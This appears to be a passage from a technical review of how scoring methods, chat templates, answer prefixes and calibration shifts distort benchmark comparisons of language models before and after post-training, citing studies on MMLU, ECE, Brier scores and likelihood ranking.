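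On the survey questions, the two readings disagreed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained much, but not all, of this disagreement. The smallest model refused to answer about half the questions, but letter scoring recorded an opinion anyway. Asking for a letter first reduced the mismatch for every model except one Mistral version. Showing an example left a larger mismatch than asking did in five of the six models. The example ended with "Answer: C", and the first-token reading of Llama 2 70B was then C about 85% of the time, although its written answers were more evenly spread.

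Survey questions have no right answers, so the MMLU results are more relevant to capability. With the prompt that asked for a single letter, the two readings disagreed on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B, and its accuracy was 41.0% from the text and 34.9% from the first token. For Llama 2 70B, they disagreed on 13.2% of questions, and the accuracies were 55.6% and 53.9%. For the newer Mistral version, the accuracies were 53.6% and 53.2%. The accuracy gap is much smaller than the disagreement rate because sometimes both readings are wrong, and cases where only the text is right are partly offset by cases where only the first token is right.

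A model's generated text isn't a perfect guide to its knowledge either. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, so it scored zero there when graded on its text. That score accurately reflects its behaviour but doesn't show whether it could have picked the right option.

A follow-up by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, tested which reading holds up better when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. They introduced typos, swapped letters and words, and shuffled the options on MMLU, then measured how much each model's answers varied using entropy:

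H = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a)

Here P(a) is the share of runs in which the model chose answer a. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0, and one that splits its answers evenly between two options has an entropy of 1.

| Model | Mismatch between readings | Entropy when options move, first token | Entropy when options move, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
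| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The text answers were more stable than the first-token answers for every model except Mistral, whose first token usually matched its text. Gemma's accuracy was 50.8% when measured from the text and 30.2% from the first token. Correcting the first-token probabilities for letter bias helped, but the text answers still showed less bias on the two models with a mismatch above 50%.

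Llama 2 starts its replies with a space token and Gemma usually starts with "Answer:", so the researchers also scored the later position where the answer letter should appear. The results became slightly more robust but were still worse than those from the text of the replies, so position was only part of the problem.

A model can give the same wrong answer consistently, but a score that changes when the answer options are reordered is poorly suited to detecting a small loss in capability. Neither study tested base models, so the gaps show how much letter scoring can understate a chat model's ability, but not how much error it would introduce into a comparison before and after post-training.

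### Newer models

Newer models follow instructions much better than these did, but the mismatch persists. Cappelletti and colleagues tested eight instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, on 14 benchmarks. They scored each model normally and then again with the prefix "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is: " inserted at the start of its reply. The table gives their MMLU results for four of the models.

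| Model | Top token is a valid letter, no prefix | Same, with prefix | Letter-scored accuracy, no prefix | Same, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

Without the prefix, the most likely next word for three of the four models was usually not a letter. Their accuracy fell surprisingly little because they still ranked the letters fairly well, much as in the Qwen3-4B test with the extra space. But Gemma 2 9B scored 33.9% without the prefix and 72.1% with it, so an evaluator who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model knew little.

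More recent models can also show almost no mismatch between the highest-scoring letter and the written answer. Guo and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models 240 reading questions each, using the chat template with reasoning turned off and an instruction to answer with exactly one of A, B, C or D. The two matched in all 719 cases where the reply named a letter. How well the first token represents the model's answer therefore depends on the whole scoring setup as well as the model.

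### Four scores from the same weights

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, shows how much the scoring path can matter. He tested a single model, which his records identify as Qwen3-14B, on the same 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways:

| Prompt and scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chat template, no examples, written answer | 77.2% |
| Chat template, five examples, written answer | 75.2% |
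| Plain prompt, five examples, letter scoring | 75.8% |
| Chat template, letter scoring at the first position | 21.1% |

The first three scores are within two points of each other, and each has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The fourth is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. This failure came from combining letter scoring with the chat template. Letter scoring worked with the plain prompt, and the weights were identical, so the model hadn't lost its knowledge.

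Suppose a developer had scored a base model with the plain prompt and its chat version with the template. If the base model had also scored 75.8%, post-training would have appeared to cause a 54.7-point loss of knowledge. Most researchers would suspect a bug, but a smaller error would be more dangerous because they might believe it. When Verma compared letter scoring under a chat template to written answers on other models, the gap was 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B. A 12.6-point drop could easily be mistaken for real forgetting. The Mistral gap may be due to chance, since Verma planned only 500 questions for these replications.

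Verma did not isolate the cause. He suggests that the models may differ in where their templates place the answer, how they tokenize the letters, how well calibrated their option probabilities are, or how post-training shaped their replies.

Other work makes the first two plausible. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) points out that Qwen's reasoning models are meant to reason between special markers before answering, and the harness's chat-formatted version of MMLU-Pro doesn't allow for this. If a model is meant to open with a reasoning marker, the first token shouldn't be an answer letter. Spacing can also cause trouble. When an evaluator turns on the chat template, lm-evaluation-harness removes the space it normally puts before each answer. Guo and colleagues found that the templates of Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 and Falcon 7B Instruct end without a space or line break, and in their forecasting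 test these models often produced whitespace first. An evaluator looking for a bare letter or number in that position would be one token too early.

### Removing the template, adding examples or starting the answer

The simplest remedy is to leave out the template. This worked in Verma's experiment, and *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English models, reports that some instruction-tuned models do better without it on certain tasks. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues dropped the template for all six of their instruction-tuned models to avoid failures that occurred in an earlier set-up, which cut off written answers after 50 tokens.

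But removing the template helps some models and hurts others. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) scored 30 models on quiz questions by comparing the probabilities of the answer texts, and repeated the test with chat templates for most of the models. On 3,300 English questions, adding the template lowered Qwen 3.5 27B's score from 50% to 37% but raised Olmo 3.1 32B's from 45% to 54%. Sampling error is below one point for each score. The template therefore affects answer-text scoring too.

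Another option is to include worked examples, which can show a chat model what kind of answer to give, as they do for a base model. With the chat template on, the harness presents each example as an earlier exchange in which the assistant replied with only the answer. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a five-example MMLU test of this kind. It takes the model's most probable token as the answer, and if that isn't a valid letter, it uses the most probable of A to D. This fallback makes the method almost the same as ordinary letter scoring, since a letter that is the most probable token overall is also the most probable of the four letters. The final score therefore doesn't show how often the model's most probable token wasn't a valid letter, but reporting how often the fallback was used would.

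Examples can also distort scores. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, and its accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions ranged from 35.8%, with the original order, to 69.8%. Five orders on one model are too few to show how common such swings are, but the result is a good reason to keep the order the same across checkpoints and to try more than one.

The most direct remedy is to write the start of the answer for the model. The harness's gen_prefix setting does this by placing text such as "The answer is: " after the marker that opens the assistant's reply, or at the end of the prompt if there is no chat template. The base model and the chat model can then continue from the same words, at a point where a letter makes sense. Guo and colleagues found only nine task files in the harness that use the setting.

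Starting the model's reply with an answer prefix tends to work better than asking for a letter in the question. On MMLU, Cappelletti and colleagues found that an instruction to answer only with an option raised Llama 3.1 8B from 63.1% to 63.7%, while the prefix raised it to 68.4%. The instruction lowered Mistral Nemo from 65.1% to 58.1%, while the prefix raised it to 66.0%. Averaged over the benchmarks, the prefix improved all eight models, by 1.8 to 25.9 points.

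Adding a prefix doesn't always work. With one, Gemma 7B fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, and Phi-4's most probable token was still not a letter on most MMLU questions. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), which studies how models pick a number, found that with a prefix, Mistral 7B Instruct had a probability below 0.0001 of giving any valid number. Evaluators therefore need to measure M again after adding a prefix.

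A prefix that raises M may still not fix the measurement, as Wiegreffe and colleagues stress in their paper's title. In Guo and colleagues' forecasting test, starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about " raised the median M on the Qwen3 models above 0.9999, and the average AUC rose from 0.49 to 0.62. However, the forecasts still had slightly worse squared error than a constant forecast of 50%. Deleting the instruction from the quoted question raised M almost as much on these models but produced a lower AUC than the prefix.

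A prefix also changes the task by preventing the model from reasoning first, refusing, or rejecting all the options. This is suitable for testing immediate recall, and it puts a reasoning model on more equal terms with its base model. But a test with a prefix can't show whether the model kept its ability to work through a hard question.

### The same prompt or each model's own format

Researchers disagree about whether a base model and its post-trained version should get the same prompt. Those in favor argue that if only the weights change, the prompt can't explain a difference in scores. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) deliberately used the same sentence-completion prompts for both kinds of model. It acknowledges that this could be unfair to the instruction-tuned models, which were trained to answer questions. It also retested 21 of them with questions in their own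 templates.

That unfairness is the main argument for native formats. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, advises evaluators to make sure formatting isn't a bottleneck, so that they test the model's full capability. In addition, people will use a chat model through its template, so a score measured without the template may not reflect how the model performs in practice.

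Testing each model in its native format mixes the effect of post-training with that of the template, a problem that a shared prompt avoids. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* acknowledges this problem in its comparison of a base model on plain prompts with its chat version on chat-formatted prompts. The prompts can differ even more when the wording also changes, as in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), where base models complete a statement while instruction-tuned models answer a direct question. As a compromise, *Mind the Gap* (2025) keeps the wording identical and adds only the template's special tokens for the tuned models.

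When testing whether a capability survived post-training, a shared plain prompt is more likely to show a false loss because it suits the base model. If the chat model matches the base model anyway, that is fairly good evidence of retention, unless post-training also improved its handling of lettered options. Worked examples reduce that risk by teaching both models the format. If each model uses its native format, the chat template might help the chat model enough to hide a loss, or it might move the answer away from the scored position and create the appearance of one.

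Neither choice is good enough alone. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), which compares the decisions of base and post-trained models, tests both kinds of model with and without the chat template. Every prompt ends with the start of a structured answer, so the model gives its decision at the same place in all four conditions. The main comparison uses each model's native format, with the template for post-trained models and without it for base models. The other two conditions are controls.

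The same design would help a retention test, even if the base model's score with the template were meaningless, because the most useful comparison is between the chat model's two scores. If the chat model does well with a plain prompt and badly with its template, as in Verma's experiment, the knowledge is still there and the format causes the low score. If it scores below the base model in both formats, and puts most of its probability on the answer letters each time, a real loss is much more likely.

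## Calibration after post-training

Post-training can greatly change the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters, even when the evaluator looks for them at the right position. For example, a base model might give its preferred answer a probability of 0.6, while the chat version gives the same answer 0.9. If both are right 60% of the time, the base model is calibrated and the chat model is overconfident. Many studies report a change like this, and readers could easily mistake it for a loss of knowledge.

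### Measuring calibration

On a multiple-choice test, researchers usually rescale the probabilities of the options so that they add up to 1. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, define a model's confidence in option j on question x as

c(j | x) = P(j | x) / [P(A | x) + P(B | x) + P(C | x) + P(D | x)]

With four options, the model's confidence in its chosen answer is always at least 25%. Rescaling discards M, the total probability of the letters.

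A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. To check this, evaluators sort the questions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions n in each bin out of N in total:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

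Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence averages 90% and it gets 70% right. On the other 40 its confidence averages 50% and it gets 45% right. Then

ECE = 0.6 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.45 − 0.50| = 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14

or 14%. Because the model is overconfident in both bins, this is the same as its average confidence (74%) minus its accuracy (60%). Post-training could therefore raise the ECE of an overconfident model by making it more confident or by making it less accurate. Only the second is a loss of capability, and the accuracy score would already show it.

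A low ECE doesn't show that a model is capable either. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model only to reduce its calibration error, it drifted towards random guessing, with an accuracy of 25% and almost no calibration error. The Brier score is harder to satisfy in this way. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

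Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (confidence_i − outcome_i)²

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that this score reaches its minimum only when the probabilities match the true frequencies, whereas a model can push its ECE towards zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. They also warn that the ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins.

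### Options, words and meanings

Besides assigning probabilities to the listed options, a model can state its confidence in words, such as "I am 80% sure". Stated confidence matters more to users of a chat model because they see it and not the probabilities. The two can differ considerably in calibration. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both across the 57 subjects of MMLU. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat had an average ECE of 16.2% for its option probabilities and 27.2% for its stated confidence, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct had 12.9% and 11.2%, respectively.

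Open-ended questions have no listed options, and a model can phrase one answer in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, 2025) therefore measure what they call semantic calibration. They sample 50 responses to a question and group those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They take the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence.

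A model can do well on one kind of calibration and badly on another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a DPO-trained Mistral 7B had an ECE of 33.5% on multiple-choice letters but a semantic calibration error of only 7.4% on sampled answers to trivia questions. Vicuna 7B, another chat model, had errors of 5.8% on the letters and 14.2% on the trivia answers. The two tests used different questions as well as different measures, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is a good reason not to assume that results for sampled answers also hold for letters.

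### Early findings and why they disagreed

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt labelled the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples. It got worse when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the models were reluctant to choose.

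Kadavath and colleagues then tried a quick experiment on models trained with RLHF, which at first looked very badly calibrated. They adjusted the temperature T by raising each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so they sum to 1. A temperature above 1 undoes sharpening. For example, T = 2.5 changes probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 to about 0.56, 0.18, 0.14 and 0.12. The same temperature largely repaired calibration on three different evaluations.

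Correcting calibration with a single temperature bears on whether the model retained its knowledge, because a temperature can't supply missing knowledge. It applies the same adjustment to every question and doesn't change which answer letter scores highest. If it restores calibration, most of the distortion was a general increase in confidence, and the probabilities still carried useful information about which answers were likely to be right. Kadavath and colleagues warned, however, that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature couldn't fix.

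The following year, OpenAI reported a similar change in GPT-4. On a subset of MMLU, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, with an ECE of 0.7%. Post-training raised the ECE to 7.4%, although it barely changed GPT-4's average score on a separate set of exams. OpenAI compared the model only before and after post-training, so the results don't show which stage worsened calibration.

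*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined the stages separately, using LLaMA-7B. Instruction tuning, a form of SFT, generally harmed calibration, and the harm grew with more passes over the data. Training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses generated by an OpenAI model, harmed calibration more than training on conversations written by volunteers. RLHF on top of the Alpaca-trained model caused no significant further harm. Accuracy remained generally stable throughout.

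This result contradicts the earlier ones less than it seems to. Zhu and colleagues compared their RLHF model with one that instruction tuning had already made overconfident, while OpenAI compared its finished model with the base model. For RLHF, Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA had limited the damage to calibration. Their result therefore shows that light RLHF can leave calibration about where instruction tuning left it, but heavier training might not.

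The choice of error measure also affects the result. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on five benchmarks. They measured confidence from the option letters and, in two ways, from the answer texts. Some post-trained models had a lower ECE than their base models, including OLMo-7B on HellaSwag and Llama-3-8B on the humanities subjects of MMLU.

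The ECE usually uses only the model's top answer. Oh and Hwang also used the static calibration error (SCE), which checks the probability of every option. If a model assigns a 2% probability to many options, and 8% of those options are correct, the SCE counts the mismatch even though the model never chose them. With letter scoring, post-training increased the SCE for every model on every benchmark. When they scored each answer text by its least probable token instead, post-training lowered the SCE in four cases, by 1.3% to 6.3% of its original value.

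Oh and Hwang call the combination of SCE and letters a stricter analysis, with good reason, because letters avoid the overlap between similar answer texts. But they chose to focus on SCE after seeing that it rose more consistently, which makes the uniform result somewhat less impressive. They also used no worked examples, so some of the measured harm could come from scoring the wrong position.

### Preference collapse

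Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse. If 60% of people prefer one response to another, an accurate model of their preferences would give the preferred response 60% of the pair's combined probability. RLHF and DPO tend to push that share well above 60%. According to Xiao and colleagues, this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct.

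Four post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 14.2% to 20.1% on questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. After further fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, their ECEs fell to between 2.4% and 6.5%, and their accuracy rose by 1.4 to 4.0 points. The fine-tuning also reduced ECE on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data. For instance, the ECE of OLMo 2 7B on that benchmark fell from 13.3% to 2.3%.

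These figures don't show how common the problem is, because Xiao and colleagues chose models for their poor calibration. They left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent. The accuracy gains are also hard to interpret, because the fine-tuning taught the models to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. The models may have become better at the format without learning or recovering any facts.

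The repair may be fragile. Jin and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, repeated it on the same four models with a similar mix of questions, and the ECE after fine-tuning was about 24% on all four. The two papers also reported very different ECEs for some of the models before any repair, such as 14.2% and 5.8% for Vicuna. ECE evidently depends heavily on the questions and the set-up, so a difference between two papers can't show that one model is better calibrated than another.

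### Why the training loss matters

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why only some kinds of training preserve calibration. Pretraining and SFT use the log loss, the negative log-probability of the reference text. This is a proper loss, meaning that a model minimises it on average by giving each outcome its true probability.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives 70% to an answer that is right 60% of the time on questions like this. Its average loss is

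−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 ≈ 0.696

Lowering the model's confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to about 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should find easy improvements like this one, provided the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type can reduce its loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds these adjustments, and they support the conjecture with experiments.

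A reward for correct answers works differently. If the model gives the first answer with probability c and earns 1 for being right, its expected reward is

0.6c + 0.4(1 − c) = 0.4 + 0.2c

Expected reward is highest when a model always gives its best guess (c = 1), rather than varying its answers in proportion to their chances of being right. If that guess has a 60% chance of being right, the model will be 100% confident but 60% accurate. The KL penalty limits this effect but doesn't remove the incentive. Training that makes sampled answers more accurate can therefore also make a model overconfident.

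To test the explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base Mistral 7B with two models trained from it, one with SFT and the other with SFT and then DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The shared base makes the comparison useful, but it concerns the meanings of sampled answers to open-ended questions. In their broader set of more than 650 evaluations, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered directly, while instruction-tuned models often weren't.

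Luo and colleagues found similar evidence for letters when they tested three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on MedMCQA. The ECE was 14.9% after SFT, 25.1% after SFT and DPO, and 25.2% after a further stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The large increase came with DPO, as the explanation predicts. The last stage also maximised a reward but barely changed the ECE, perhaps because the model was already so overconfident.

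But an ECE of 14.9% after SFT is high. Three base models from other lineages or versions had errors of 4.4% to 9.5% on the same benchmark. Zhu and colleagues also found that SFT harmed calibration, so training with a proper loss doesn't guarantee calibration on an exam. A proper loss encourages calibration on text like the training data, and a few passes over a small, repetitive set of instructions may teach a model very little about how confident to be on medical questions.

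### Whether one temperature works everywhere

If post-training multiplied a model's confidence by the same factor everywhere, a single temperature would correct it on every benchmark. Kadavath and colleagues' result with T = 2.5 suggests something close to this. Jin and colleagues tested the idea by fitting temperatures on Alpaca's general instructions and, separately, on a mixture of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. They then measured ECE on other questions from the same mixture.

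| Model | No adjustment | Temperature fitted on general instructions | Temperature fitted on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 17.8% | 25.1% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.8% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.2% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 27.4% | 5.6% |

The temperature fitted on general instructions made calibration worse for two models and better for the other two, while the one fitted on multiple-choice questions worked well for all four. A single temperature was therefore enough to remove most of the calibration error, but it had to be fitted to the kind of test being scored.

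Temperatures seem to transfer better between multiple-choice benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues fitted theirs on questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA, then applied them to ARC-Challenge. The ECE fell for all four models, though Vicuna's fell from 8.5% to 2.2% and OLMo's only from 13.3% to 11.6%. An evaluator who wants to correct for overconfidence should fit a separate temperature for each checkpoint and benchmark, using questions that are not in the final test.

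### What overconfidence does to benchmark scores

Uniform sharpening leaves letter-scored accuracy unchanged, but it changes every score that uses the size of the probabilities. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives the four options of every question probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Over ten questions, the right answer is the 0.6 option six times, the 0.2 option twice, and each 0.1 option once. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities sharpens them to about 0.857, 0.095, 0.024 and 0.024.

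| Measure | Before sharpening | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| ECE | 0% | 25.7% |
| Mean probability of the right answer | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.31 |

The model's knowledge is unchanged, but a researcher tracking the mean probability of the right answer would report a large improvement, while one tracking the Brier score would report worse performance.

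The MC2 score of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, has the same weakness. Each question comes with several true and false answers, and MC2 is the share of their total probability that goes to the true ones. If two true answers have 0.3 each and a false one has 0.4, the score is 0.60. Squaring the probabilities, which sharpens the distribution, lowers the score to 0.53. If one true answer has 0.5 and two false ones have 0.25 each, squaring raises the score from 0.50 to 0.67. A change in a model's average MC2 can therefore come from sharpening alone, and its direction depends on how the probability was spread among the answers.

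Luo and colleagues' results suggest that something similar happens in real training. The Brier score of Llama 3.1 8B on MedMCQA worsened from 0.237 after SFT to 0.282 after DPO. They then adjusted each version's temperature, using the base model's confidence as a guide on questions where that version and the base model chose the same option. The adjusted scores were 0.213 after SFT, 0.212 after DPO and 0.212 after the final stage, so almost the whole difference had come from the scale of the model's confidence. Equal Brier scores could still hide small changes that cancel out, but they are much stronger evidence that the model kept its capability than the unadjusted scores are that it lost some.

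The effect on answer-text scores is less predictable, because sharpening or flattening each token's distribution can change which option wins. Among other methods, Jin and colleagues tested label smoothing, which trains a model to leave some probability on the wrong answers. After this training on multiple-choice questions, OLMo's letter accuracy rose from 59.7% to 62.1%, but its average on five likelihood-scored benchmarks, including HellaSwag and PIQA, fell from 71.3% to 55.8%. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the model lost real ability on those tasks or the smoothing disrupted its ranking of the answer texts.

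A model's calibration can change with the prompt, even when its weights stay the same. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on mathematics problems when prompted to answer immediately, but underconfident when prompted to reason first. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the most common answer after reasoning was almost always right, yet many individual samples gave a different answer. In the settings where Nakkiran and colleagues expected good calibration, they also found no correlation between a model's accuracy and its calibration error.

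Some changes in confidence do reflect a real loss. If a model gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, users can tell when it might be mistaken. Post-training could make confidence a less reliable sign of mistakes without changing any answers, so accuracy would not reveal the loss. An evaluator could check for this by fitting a temperature to each checkpoint and then comparing Brier scores. If accuracy is equal but the post-trained model's Brier score is still clearly worse, its confidence has become less informative, not just higher.

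Developers rarely publish the figures needed for such a check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reports and model cards for nine recent model families or releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3, and found no calibration results.

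## Likelihood scores compared with generated answers

An evaluator can also test a model by having it write an answer and grading the text. If both methods measured the same thing, likelihood scoring would be an easier substitute for grading written answers, and post-training would raise or lower both scores together.

Researchers disagree about which method better isolates the ability being tested. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of regional knowledge, uses generated answers, partly because tokenization and length corrections can bias likelihood scores. It acknowledges that its scores may also reflect the ability to follow a format. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) uses likelihood scoring to keep format-following out of its measure of reasoning. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of advanced mathematics questions,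 uses likelihood scoring for open models and generated answers for closed models, whose probabilities aren't available. Its scores for the two groups are comparable only if the two methods give equivalent results.

### Ranking statements by likelihood

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues made the largest comparison in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, testing 95 open-weight models on 88,910 questions from ten multiple-choice datasets. The models had 0.1 to 104 billion parameters and included both base and instruction-tuned versions where available.

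Their likelihood measure removed the multiple-choice format. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, turned each option into a declarative statement, keeping as much of the question's wording as possible. For example, the options for "What is the capital of Australia?" would become statements such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The researchers discarded questions for which gpt-oss-20b wrote the wrong number of statements. In a sample of about 900 items, two judge models classified 99% of the statements as preserving the original meaning, and one judge classified the statements for a question as sharing a sentence structure in 95% of cases.

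The researchers then gave each statement to the tested model with nothing before it and calculated its perplexity, which falls as the log-likelihood per token rises. The statement with the lowest perplexity counted as the model's answer.

For the prompted measure, they showed the model the question and its options, told it to output only the letter of the correct option, and let it write at most 15 tokens. The prompt's wording differed slightly between base and instruction-tuned models, and tuned models that had a chat template also used it.

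Statement accuracy rose slowly with model size and then levelled off, and it was nearly the same for base and instruction-tuned models. Prompted accuracy rose steeply, from often far below statement accuracy in small models to far above it in large ones. It overtook statement accuracy at a smaller size in instruction-tuned models than in base models. The pattern was similar on all ten datasets, although the size at which prompted accuracy moved ahead varied.

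A researcher who used only statement ranking would therefore have concluded that instruction tuning changed very little, although prompting showed a clear improvement.

### The control with ordinary likelihood scoring

In a preliminary experiment with 51 models, Bondielli and colleagues scored each option as a continuation of a prompt that contained the question and all the options. This method is more standard than ranking free-standing statements, which most benchmarks don't do. Base and instruction-tuned models received the same prompt. The likelihood scores rose with model size about as steeply as prompted accuracy did, and the slopes did not differ significantly (p = 0.58). The researchers conclude that standard likelihood scoring largely reflects the same answer-selection skill as prompting.

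Once the model could see the options, likelihood scores behaved much like prompted answers. This partly supports the use of ordinary benchmarks, because it means the flat scores on statements don't show that likelihood scores in general are insensitive to instruction tuning.

The defence holds better for broad trends than for individual models. Across the 51 models, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.54. These models ranged from 0.135 to 67 billion parameters, so two good measures of the same ability should have agreed more closely, if only because both would separate the smallest models from the largest. A non-significant difference between the slopes also doesn't prove that they are equal. A retention test compares two particular checkpoints, and either one could score well with one method and badly with the other.

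The short written answers also make the similar slopes less surprising. At temperature 0, a model writes its most probable token, so if its reply starts with a bare letter, letter scoring would pick the same letter. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark about the morals of fables, compared the two methods on 100 questions with Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o. Each model had about the same accuracy whether it was scored by its first generated token or its letter probabilities. The methods can disagree much more when the reply starts with other words, as in the first-token mismatches described earlier, or when the model reasons first.

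If ordinary likelihood scores depend on how well a model chooses among the listed answers, an improvement in this skill after post-training could hide a loss of knowledge.

### Whether tuning mainly improves answer selection

Bondielli and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning mainly helps a model turn its weak preferences into explicit choices, without substantially changing the probabilities it learned in pretraining.

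In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Gemma 4 E2B, only topic names. The model wrote its own questions and answers, filtered them for consistency, and trained on what remained. Its MMLU accuracy rose by 10.2 points. The training supplied no outside facts, so the model had probably become better at using what it already knew or at handling the test format.

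*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) summarises a study by Lin and colleagues (2024), which compared models' token probabilities before and after instruction tuning and found that most of the shifts were in stylistic tokens, such as transitional words.

But tuning can change probabilities a lot. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* compared how 15 base models and their tuned versions pick a number, and every tuned model spread its choices less evenly than its base model. One base model picked 17 most often, with a probability of 0.178. Its tuned version picked 15 with a probability of 0.993 and almost never picked 17, so tuning had not simply strengthened an existing preference. However, picking a number has no right answer, so the experiment doesn't show that tuning changes the probabilities of factual answers as much.

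*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) comes closer to testing knowledge. On a probe that sampled repeated answers to 100 questions about areas, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.88 before tuning and 0.59 after. The paper suggests that when tuning causes a large drop, some right answers no longer appear in the model's samples. When the drop is small, it suggests, the right answers still appear but the model selects poorly among the sampled answers. Tuning can therefore make selection worse as well as better.

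The statement measure may also be too insensitive to detect a change in knowledge caused by tuning. It improved only modestly over a nearly thousandfold increase in parameters, although larger models generally know far more. "Sydney" is also a more common word than "Canberra", and perplexity doesn't correct for word frequency. For most models, the average gap between the two best statements was close to zero, so small differences in wording could determine which one ranked first.

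The evidence that tuning improves answer selection is fairly good, although some of the gain in the 95-model study may have come from giving the tuned models different prompts. The evidence that tuning does not change the underlying knowledge is much weaker, because scores on an insensitive measure would stay flat whether or not that knowledge changed.

### How large the disagreement is

In *daVinci-LLM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of scoring method can change which of two base models looks better. On MMLU, OLMo-2-7B scored 65.93% by likelihood and Qwen-2.5-3B scored 65.73%. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, Qwen led by 2.90 points. The researchers attribute the difference to pretraining data. In their view, question-and-answer text teaches a model both facts and how to express what it knows as an answer.

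With about 14,000 test questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, so the two models were effectively tied on likelihood scoring, but their scores differed by nearly three points when they generated answers. Qin and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but this comparison doesn't test it, because the models also differ in size and in the rest of their training. If it is right, it matters for post-training too, because instruction tuning adds many questions and answers. Two checkpoints could have equal likelihood scores and still differ in how well they write answers.

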